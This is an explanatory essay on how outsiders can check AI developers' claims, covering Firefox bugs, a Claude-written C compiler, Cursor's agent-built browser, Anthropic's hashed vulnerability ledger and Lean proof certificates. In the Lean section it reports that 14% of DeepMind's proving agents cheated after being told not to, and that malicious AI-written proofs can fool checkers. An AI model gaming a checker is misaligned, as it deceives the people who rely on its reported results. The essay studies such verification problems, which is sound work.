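Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. In May it made an exception and published 12 reports on bugs it had recently fixed. One described a 15-year-old bug in the code for a rarely noticed part of web forms, and another a 20-year-old bug in XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Several described ways to escape the sandbox.

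The sandbox escapes answer part of the criticism in the flyingpenguin post, which had pointed out that the bugs credited to Anthropic were nearly all memory errors in areas that fuzzers had covered for a decade, while human reporters had found the flaws that crossed security boundaries. Mozilla writes that sandbox escapes are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing, so the released reports are good evidence that its AI system could find flaws that older automatic tools tended to miss. They are weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because Mozilla's list does not show which model found each bug, and Mozilla's engineers had already used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes.

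The 12 bug reports are not a sample of the 271 bugs. Mozilla described them only as reports behind recent fixes and called its selection "somewhat arbitrary". Four of the 12 bug numbers appear in the three lists for Firefox 150. The other eight may belong to other releases, or Mozilla may have recorded them separately. Even the four could be among the 45 bugs that Mozilla found by other means.

An outsider in May could therefore establish that Firefox 150 fixed at least 316 internally found security bugs, inspect the code that changed, and read a few reports in full. The outsider still had to take Mozilla's word for which 271 of the 316 came from Mythos Preview and how Mozilla rated each one. Mozilla's word deserves more weight than Anthropic's would, but Mozilla was a partner with early access to an unreleased system, and it described the work as a collaboration with Anthropic. Later releases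 have the same gap. The grouped record in Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 151 again credits staff and the fuzzing team without naming a model.

The public record shows that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. It is less clear how much of the increase is due to Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits both better models and improvements to its harness, which can write and run test cases to check whether a suspected bug is real. Over 100 people also contributed code to the effort. Mozilla built the harness with Opus 4.6 before switching models, and it reports that the newer model was better at every stage. However, it does not say how many bugs each model found in the same code with the same budget.

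Patches also don't show how many searches were run in total, because failed searches leave no commits. Mozilla's engineers saw in the harness's logs that the AI had often tried to escape the sandbox by a route that a change to Firefox's design had already closed. Nobody outside Mozilla could have learned about those attempts from the code.

### A C compiler that strangers could run

Public code can be a more direct test when the claim is that an AI system wrote it, because outsiders can download the program and see whether it works. On 5 February 2026, Carlini announced in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The project took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of code. Carlini reported that the compiler could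 build a working copy of Linux 6.9 for three families of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

He also listed the compiler's limits. Claude had only started on an assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine code, and a linker, which joins the resulting pieces into one program. Both were still buggy, so the demonstration used those of GCC, the standard free compiler. One stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs needs 16-bit code, which Claude's compiler could not make small enough, so it used GCC for that too. The programs Claude's compiler produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off.

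Within hours of the release, a user reported following the project's own example and finding that the compiler could not build "hello world", the traditional first program. On a fresh installation of two common versions of Linux, it failed to find some standard files. The report drew more than 200 comments, many of them mocking. The failure was fair evidence that nobody had tried the instructions on a range of computers, but looking for files in the wrong place is a small fault and has little bearing on whether a compiler can translate C.

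harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes a more demanding test, published three days after the announcement. The compiler processed all 2,844 C files in Linux 6.9 without an error. The attempt to link them then failed with 40,784 errors, so there was no finished kernel to run. The tester concluded that the Linux claim "needs a footnote".

Carlini's post already contained much of that footnote. The tester used GCC for the 16-bit code and for files already written in assembly language, while Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker throughout. The tester traced the errors to faulty information in the files passed to the linker, which an unreliable assembler could produce. The failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's demonstration was false, but it does show how much the result depended on tools that Claude did not write.

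The repository's introductory page, *Claude's C Compiler*, makes stronger claims than the announcement. It lists an assembler and a linker among the parts built from scratch and states that the compiler needs no outside tools. Claude also wrote this page, except for one paragraph in which a human warns that nobody has validated any of the code. Claude continued to change the project after the announcement, which might explain the difference, but the page is still only a claim about the code, even though it is stored with it.

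Speed tests gave very different results. In the harshanu.space test, a version of the database program SQLite built with Claude's compiler gave correct results but took two hours and six minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds taken by GCC's unoptimised version. One of the 42 operations took up 7,432 seconds, nearly all of that time. Without it, the slowdown would have been roughly tenfold. The tester blamed the compiler's habit of moving values in and out of memory, which made each step about four times slower, and argued that this compounds over a billion steps. But if every step is four times slower, the whole program is only four times slower. GCC's version also finished the operation in 0.047 seconds, too fast for a billion steps. The two versions were probably doing different work, perhaps because of a compilation error that did not affect the answer.

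In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran tested a smaller program that simulates a simple theoretical computer. When compiled with Claude's compiler, the program ran 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised version but 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised version, a better result than Carlini's own description would suggest. The harshanu.space test also found that Claude's compiler produced exactly the same file whether optimisation was turned on or off, which Carlini's post did not mention.

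### Searching for wrong answers

The most informative test came from John Regehr, whose research group makes tools that generate random C programs to expose compiler errors. The worst such error is a miscompilation, in which the compiler reports no problem but produces a program that gives wrong results. Someone had already run two of the group's tools, Csmith and YARPGen, on Claude's compiler. It miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and five of 101 from YARPGen. These rates are higher than a casual reader of "99%" would expect, but they measure something different. Claude could keep correcting its code until it passed the available test suites, whereas the random programs were new.

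Regehr (2026) then repeatedly ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the compiler. Many of the errors involved the difference between signed numbers and unsigned ones, which cannot be negative. In a 32-bit unsigned calculation, for example, C requires −8 to become 4,294,967,288, but Claude's compiler could treat it as −8. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool produced no miscompilation, so the true failure rate on programs of the same kind is probably below about 1 in 67,000.

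Regehr had thought the compiler might be so specialised for its original tests that nobody could make it work more generally. Eleven repairs were enough to rule that out for the parts of C that his tools cover. But Codex and an expert who knew how to find the faults helped produce the repaired version, so its results can't be credited to Claude alone. Regehr found the compiler impressive at some level, but not even a useful prototype by the standards of people who work on production compilers. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, was generally impressed with the code, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*.

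The project's public record is consistent with Claude having written all of the code, but it cannot rule out human edits. The project's history includes the small files the agents used to claim tasks, which supports Carlini's account of how they worked. The code also has features that a human author would be unlikely to add. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) notes that the compiler handles some rare calculations with fractional numbers in advance, for little benefit, and that each of its 32 source directories has its own detailed guide.

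The claim that the compiler was written "from scratch" also needs qualification. The agents had no internet access, but Regehr points out that Codex's training data includes many C compilers, and the same is very likely true of Claude's. The agents also had Carlini's help. He wrote tests and set up automatic checks when new features kept breaking old ones. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same Linux bug, he had GCC compile most of the kernel and Claude's compiler only a random part of it. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that part, and each agent could work on a different part. Claude may still have written 100% of the code, as claimed, but the project depended on this help.

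### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor published a claim that initially fared worse. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* says the company gave hundreds of AI agents the goal of "building a web browser from scratch", and that they ran for almost a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The post linked to the code and showed a screenshot but did not state how well the browser worked. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote on the social network X that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

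Programmers who tried to build Cursor's experimental browser found that it did not compile. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) reported dozens of compiler errors and a series of failed automatic checks, and that the project had accepted recent changes despite those failures. The critique argued that something described as a browser should at least compile and load a basic page, even if it does not rival Chrome.

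Cursor fixed this within days. In a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports that he followed newly added instructions on 19 January and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own site was readable, but a quotation mark was repeated in the wrong places. He took the glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply put a new window around an existing browser's display code, and he called the result very impressive.

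Both reports were accurate for the version of the code they covered. The first showed that the public code did not support Cursor's announcement when Cursor made it, and the second showed that the agents' work was much closer to a browser than the failed builds suggested. Because a repository changes, a test is only meaningful if it identifies the commit it used, and emsh.cat later added a link to the commits in question. The repaired version worked on 19 January, but that does not show whether agents or people made the final corrections.

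A million lines of code was an accurate figure but a poor measure of what the agents had achieved, because code counts toward the total even if it does not compile. Cursor kept using the figure. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company's chief operating officer, Jordan Topoleski, told a conference audience in April about the browser of more than a million lines. In August, the company's original post still had no note about the early build failures.

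### How much of a company's code does AI write?

AI developers also make claims about how much of their code AI writes. The obvious way to check such a claim in a public repository is to calculate the share of commits that credit an AI tool. Some coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, can add a line to the commit message that names the tool as a co-author, and anyone can search for these lines.

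The result is a count of labels, which can be far from AI's actual share. Users can turn the label off, and code copied from a chatbot or accepted from an autocomplete tool usually has no label. Such a count can easily miss AI work like Regehr's repairs. Codex wrote them, but Regehr notes that none of the commits has a useful message, and readers know about Codex's role because he described it in an essay. The count can also overstate AI's share, because a label looks the same whether the tool wrote a thousand lines or corrected one, and a person can type it by hand.

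AI's share of the code also depends on the unit counted. In another project, Cursor used an agent to convert part of its own product from one programming framework to another. The agent added about 266,000 lines and removed about 193,000, for a net gain of 73,000. If people had added 100,000 lines elsewhere in the same period and removed none, AI would have written 73% of the lines added but only 42% of the net growth. Its share of commits might be tiny if the agent made its changes in a few large commits and people made theirs in many small ones.

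None of these measures covers all the work in a project. In the Firefox project, AI found the bugs, while people wrote and reviewed patches. In Carlini's project, AI wrote the compiler, and a person designed the tests that guided it. The percentage of code written by AI would make its part look small in the Firefox project and complete in Carlini's.

For most companies, outsiders cannot even count labels, because the code is private. A company's public repositories may not resemble the rest of its code, since they often contain examples, tools for customers and experiments. Readers of Cursor's January post had the browser's code, so they could discover within days that it did not compile. Lin also reported that the conversion of Cursor's product had passed the company's automatic tests but still needed careful review, and that an agent had made a video-rendering feature 25 times faster. Outsiders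 could not check either claim without the code.

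## Can a lab prove what it has found before it can publish the details?

An AI developer that has found an unfixed security flaw has a better reason to keep its evidence private than Cursor had, because the details that would convince an outsider are mostly the ones an attacker would need. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and publishes the details only after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

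For flaws reported in 2026, Anthropic usually waits no more than 135 days before publishing the details. Maintainers have 90 days to fix the flaw, and users then have up to 45 days to install the fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens both periods for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, and the wait after a fix will be 30 days, so the longest ordinary delay will be 60 or 75 days. Anthropic may add 14 days if a maintainer is making progress, and it can change any deadline in "extenuating circumstances".

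None of these periods starts until Anthropic sends its report. In June, Garrity calculated that the company would need about 2.4 years to report all 23,019 candidate flaws it had at the time if it kept to the pace of the first 60 days, though review might rule out many of them.

### Sealing a report

A hash commitment lets a finder fix the wording of a report now and publish it later. The finder runs the report through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint. The finder publishes the fingerprint at once and the report when it is safe. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint from the report and compare it with the published one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a match is evidence that the report is byte for byte the same as the one the finder originally hashed.

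If d is the document and H is the hash function, the published fingerprint is c = H(d). The method depends on two properties of this commitment. It is *binding* if nobody can find two different documents with the same fingerprint, which prevents the lab from swapping in a better report later. For SHA-3-512, the function Anthropic uses, finding such a pair would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. The commitment is *hiding* if c reveals nothing useful about d.

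A hash doesn't hide a document that is easy to guess. Suppose the sealed document is the sentence "There is a critical flaw in X", where X is one of 680 open-source projects. An attacker could hash all 680 possible sentences and find the matching fingerprint in a fraction of a second. The usual remedy is to put a long random number r in front of the document d and publish c = H(r ‖ d). If r has 256 random bits, the attacker would have to try up to 2^256 values of r for each sentence. The finder later publishes r along with the document, so readers can still check the match.

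### Anthropic's ledger

On 2 November Anthropic's public ledger contained 7,349 hashes. Each is the fingerprint of a structured text file about one finding, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its guide to the ledger. The file gives the finding's identifier and title, the project, the type of bug, its location, the exact version of the code, and when Anthropic discovered the flaw and created the entry. It also contains a description, technical details, steps for reproducing the problem, a separate hash of the file that demonstrates it, and severity ratings from Claude and the outside security firm that reviewed the finding. Anthropic enters "null" for anything it does not know or chooses not to commit to.

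The list of fields does not include a random number. Each identifier ends in eight characters that look random, but eight letters and digits allow at most about 2.8 trillion combinations, few enough for a determined attacker to search. Most entries are probably safe anyway, because the attacker would also have to guess the description and technical details exactly. Entries with many empty fields are more exposed.

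Anthropic reveals each entry in stages. Before Anthropic contacts the maintainers, the ledger shows only the hash and a commitment date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the entry's status, discovery date and severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the identifier, project and type of bug, and normally publishes the file itself. A reader can then download the file, compute its SHA-3-512 hash with a standard tool and compare the result with the ledger.

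A match shows that Anthropic has not rewritten the report since sealing it, which helps when people later disagree about severity. Claude Mythos rated one flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, or low, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Since Claude's rating is among the sealed fields, Anthropic cannot quietly lower it after a maintainer objects. If the outside firm changes its own rating, the published entry shows both the old and the new one.

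### What a matching hash leaves open

A lab can hash a false report as easily as a true one, so readers have to follow the reproduction steps on the stated version of the code, or rely on the maintainers' response, to find out whether a revealed flaw is real.

A match also does not show that an AI system found the flaw, because the sealed file has no field for the model's version, prompts or logs. If an Anthropic employee had found a flaw by hand, the entry could look the same.

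Anthropic says the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. If an entry dated 1 March first appeared in the ledger on 22 May, outsiders can be sure only that the report existed by 22 May. The difference matters for flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them. If the hash was public before the fix, Anthropic did not learn of the flaw from the fix, but if only Anthropic's own date is earlier, readers have to trust the company.

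Someone outside the company can supply a better date. Services such as OpenTimestamps and Chainpoint link a file's hash to a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter, which shows that the file existed by a certain time. An archived copy of the ledger also works if Anthropic does not control the archive. On 23 May, the Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) told a public security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries. Oracle is a partner in Project Glasswing, but Coopersmith writes that he is not involved in it. His message is a dated outside record of the number of entries, but not of the hashes.

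An archive needs the full hashes. The front page of Anthropic's dashboard shows only the first 12 characters of each, and someone could cheat by preparing two documents whose hashes start with the same 12 characters. This would take roughly 2^24 (17 million) attempts, which a laptop can do quickly.

A developer could also cheat by sealing many doubtful reports and opening only those that turned out well. Similarly, someone who seals the words "heads" and "tails" separately before a coin toss can open the right one afterwards and appear to have predicted the result. Anthropic's rules provide some protection, because the company promises never to remove a hash, and a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date. Anyone with an old copy of the ledger can check whether Anthropic has kept this promise.

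Readers usually cannot tell why Anthropic withdrew an entry before revealing it. The company may have retracted the finding, learned that someone else already knew of the flaw, or edited the report, which creates a new hash and a new entry. A withdrawn hash could therefore reflect a false alarm or a corrected typo. In some cases Anthropic also withholds a report that it published and later withdrew.

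The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates, so about four fifths of the candidates had no hash. A candidate that reviewers reject may never get one, so nobody can work out the models' false-alarm rate from the ledger.

### The totals in May and November

Besides the ledger, the dashboard shows how many findings have reached each stage. Coopersmith, Help Net Security and Garrity recorded its first figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

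| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without a firm's review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| CVE records and GHSAs | 88 patched findings with at least one | 733 identifiers |

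The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6.1% (97 of 1,596) to 12.4% (629 of 5,087). Both figures understate the share that maintainers will eventually fix, because the totals include recent reports that no one has had time to act on. If Anthropic sent 100 reports a month and maintainers fixed every flaw exactly six months later, then after eight months it would have sent 800 reports, but only 200 of the flaws (25%) would be fixed.

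Recent reports are only part of the explanation. By 2 November, every report in the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, only 39% would have led to a fix that Anthropic knew about. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the patches must have been for later reports, but it could be somewhat higher if many of the May reports were duplicates. Maintainers have also become slower or less willing to reply. They had acknowledged 91% of reports in May but 71% in November.

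The dashboard's headline figure is the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic says it has "disclosed". As Coopersmith noted in May, "disclosed" here means reported to maintainers, not made public. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them (63%) without a review by an outside firm, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may include false positives.

"Confirmed" also has a broad meaning. Six security firms engaged by Anthropic try to reproduce the findings and decide whether each one is a real bug. Their confirmed total includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable. Anthropic calls this total only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, although slower to arrive. Help Net Security reports a warning from Echo, a software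 supply-chain company, that the reviewed candidates were probably not chosen at random, so the confirmation rate may not apply to the rest.

The queue has been growing. Between May and November, Anthropic added almost 15,000 candidates but only about 3,500 reports. The number of findings that the firms had confirmed but Anthropic had not yet reported appears to have risen from about 1,260 to about 4,150, though some are duplicates that Anthropic may never need to report.

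The two figures in the last row of the table count different things. The May figure counts patched flaws that had at least one identifier. The November figure counts the identifiers themselves (230 CVE records and 503 GHSAs), whether or not a patch exists. One flaw can have several identifiers; a single FreeBSD finding, for example, has two CVE records. The increase from 88 to 733 therefore overstates the growth. The totals also cover several models. In November the dashboard attributed its findings to Mythos Preview "and other Claude models", while the May text mentioned only Mythos Preview.

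The totals for all reports, reports sent without a firm's review, and acknowledgements were lower on 2 November than a month earlier. Anthropic explains that many reported findings turned out to duplicate its other findings, and that it had stopped counting some it had withdrawn. The correction makes the November figures more reliable, but it suggests that earlier totals, perhaps including May's, were too high.

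### VulnCheck's review of the ledger

When Garrity reviewed the ledger for VulnCheck in June, Anthropic had not updated it since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. It listed 27 fixed flaws, although the company had announced 88 advisories. It omitted the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747 and gave CVE identifiers for only 14 of the flaws it listed, but Garrity said all of them had one.

Anthropic has since dealt with most of this. The November dashboard names 95 CVE records, including CVE-2026-4747 and one for a flaw in the publishing program Ghost, which Garrity had given as an example of a missing identifier. In June, Anthropic's identifier for the Ghost finding was ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR, but the CVE record is now listed under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. The identifier is one of the hashed fields, so the two entries must have different hashes. An edited report or a duplicate entry would explain the change,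 but a reader would need the June ledger to be sure.

Garrity also pointed out that ten unrevealed findings had already passed the 90-day deadline and that 168 more would do so within a month. The ledger did not change again until late August, so it cannot have shown those findings on time. Some may have had extensions or been in the waiting period after a fix. Anthropic's later updates came on 2 October and 2 November, which suggests a roughly monthly schedule. Its totals do not include the number of findings revealed by their deadline.

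Two objections remain largely unanswered. Garrity thought the disclosure policy contradicted itself, because Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but also said it would wait 45 days after a patch. The revised policy keeps this structure but shortens the periods. The two statements are compatible if the first means basic details and the second means full technical ones, but Anthropic does not explain the difference in the policy. Garrity also wanted Anthropic to publish the CVSS judgments behind each severity rating. The ledger still gives only a word such as "high", so readers cannot see which assumption led Claude to rate a flaw more severely than the software's maintainers did.

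### The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December

Flaws in widely used cryptography are harder to handle than ordinary bugs because fixing them can mean replacing an algorithm in a huge number of systems. Anthropic published its first results of this kind openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks found with Mythos Preview on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

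Even open results can be hard to check. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone can see whether the code recovers secret keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A Lean certificate, a proof that a computer can check, may help verify such claims, but experts still have to make sure it proves the right statement.

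The December findings were different because the companies published no details. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But in its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the cryptography that keeps sensitive information safe, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if the danger is serious but not immediate.

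Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any affected algorithm, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms that NIST has approved to withstand quantum computers.

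The word "weaknesses" could mean many things. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Outside experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) likewise saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Their view is a reason not to exaggerate the claim, but it is little evidence against it because they had no access to the findings.

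The government's announcement is the best outside support for the companies' claims. The NSA employs expert code-breakers and has little reason to help an AI company advertise. The companies' reports alarmed the agency, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, according to VandeHei. But the three agencies described what the companies had disclosed and did not say they had reproduced it. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed recent results reported by Anthropic and still trusted its own post-quantum standards. Those results were probably in papers that Anthropic had published on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the standards. The joint statement describes the withheld weaknesses as unrelated to those papers.

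Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which is some evidence that they believe the findings. The two companies found weaknesses separately. That would be stronger evidence if they had found the same ones, but they have not said whether they did.

The joint statement contains no hash commitment. If each company had published the hash of a full report, with a random number added, readers could later check that the report described what the company knew on 5 December and not a stronger result found since. The hash would have shown only that the report existed by that date, not when the discovery took place.

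In March, Google used a stronger method for a different threat to cryptography. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates what a quantum computer would need to break the type of cryptography that protects bitcoin. Google's researchers withheld the circuits, which are the detailed instructions for such an attack, and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. It showed that the researchers had a circuit of a certain size that correctly performs a key step of the attack on most inputs, whereas a hash would have shown only that they had some file.

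Such a proof is only as reliable as the software that produces and checks it. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's code to produce a proof of an even better circuit without making any scientific advance (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected. A similar proof for the weaknesses withheld in December would be easiest if the attacks are quick enough to run, at least against weakened versions of their targets. Outsiders cannot judge whether they are, since they do not know which algorithms are affected or how much faster the new attacks are.

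## What does a machine-checked proof settle, and what does it leave open?

A Lean certificate is a proof written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that mechanically checks whether a formal statement follows from its axioms. Anyone with the file and a large enough computer can repeat the check, so readers can confirm the formal statement without trusting the developer. The check does not establish whether the statement matches the announcement, whether someone had already proved it, or who deserves the credit.

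### How Lean checks a proof

An author usually writes a Lean proof with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction". Lean runs the tactics to build a proof term, a complete record of the logical steps. A program called the kernel then checks that record against the rules of Lean's logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a language model or a random search produced the term.

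To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, the kernel expands each number into its definition. In Lean, 2 is the number after the number after 0, and adding 2 means moving to the next number twice. Both sides come out the same, so the kernel accepts the proof. *Did you prove it?*, a Lean community checklist for people who think they have proved something, gives the example of an author writing down the statement 2 + 2 = 5 and naming it. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but no valid proof of it exists.

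A Lean project can build successfully even when its proofs have missing steps. An author can write `sorry` in place of an argument, which tells Lean to assume that step, or add any statement as an axiom, even a false one. The command `#print axioms` lists every assumption behind a theorem, including those in other files. A finished proof should depend on at most three standard axioms, which roughly let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat equivalent objects as one. If the list includes `sorryAx`, a step is missing in the proof or in a result it relies on. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the check marks in Lean's editor can appear next to a theorem even when a result it relies on is incomplete, so a screenshot of them is weak evidence that the proof is complete.

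### A valid proof of a different statement

A proof can pass all these tests and still concern the wrong statement. Suppose a developer announces that its model has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and publishes this file:

```
theorem goldbach : ∀ n : Nat, n > 2 → n % 2 = 0 →
    ∃ p q : Nat, p + q = n :=
  fun n _ _ => ⟨0, n, Nat.zero_add n⟩
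```

The first two lines state that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two numbers, p and q. The third line proves this by taking p to be 0 and q to be n. The file has no gaps and no unusual axioms, and Lean correctly accepts it. But the author forgot to require p and q to be prime, so the file proves only that every such n equals 0 plus itself. Lean does not check whether the name "goldbach" fits the statement, so its acceptance does not show that the file proves Goldbach's conjecture.

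A mistake that makes the statement false is less dangerous. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, but nobody can prove it. A completed proof is therefore some evidence against this kind of mistake, but not against one that makes the theorem easier, such as leaving out "prime".

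Some proofs require a reader to inspect far more code than others. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Mathlib's maintainers check its definitions by hand, so there is little chance that the statement is misleading.

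At the other extreme is the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem that the company Axiom has proved in Lean. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument is stronger here than it would be for the Goldbach file, because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the classification false.

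Some specialists are uneasy about the speed of this work, partly because of libraries like Tau Ceti. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to a large-scale effort to write mathematics in Lean, but think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Can the checker be fooled?

Lean's official guide distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the checker. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. This caution has some basis. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that when Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, 14% cheated after DeepMind had told them not to.

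For proofs of this kind, the guide recommends a tool called comparator. Someone the reader trusts first writes a challenge file containing the intended statement without a proof. The developer then supplies a solution, and comparator checks that its statement and all underlying definitions match the challenge exactly, that the kernel accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. If the challenge file for Goldbach's conjecture had included the word "prime", comparator would have rejected the solution above. In a simpler example from Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a similar tool, a valid proof of 1 = 1 fails because the task was to prove 2 = 2. Neither tool can detect a mistake in the challenge itself.

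The kernel can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known mathematics problem. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers submitted a fix within an hour, according to extracts from their account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

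The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug could get past comparator. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted Kumar's file because of an unrelated bug. But the Lean bug was hard to trigger by accident, because it required a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel, skipping the normal processing that would have caught the error. The episode is a reason to recheck important proofs with current versions of two kernels, but it gives little reason to doubt ordinary certificates.

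Rechecking a proof can take more memory than an outsider's computer has. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result was 13 million lines long. The company asked Xena's author to look at it, but the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled, so an outsider ran the check but on a computer arranged by the developer.

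### What "open" meant on Bloom's website

Checking the proofs in Lean would not have prevented OpenAI's mistake of October 2025, because the solutions were correct. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023 and marked each as open or solved. In a post on X, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made partial progress on 11 others. He described the problems as "open for decades", and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

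Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his website, "open" meant that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. "Found solutions" could have meant finding proofs or papers, but "previously unsolved" was wrong. The Decoder reported that the researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake. Readers now depend on screenshots and news reports for the original wording of the deleted posts.

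The model's literature search was still useful. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, considered literature searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, especially where papers are scattered or use inconsistent terms.

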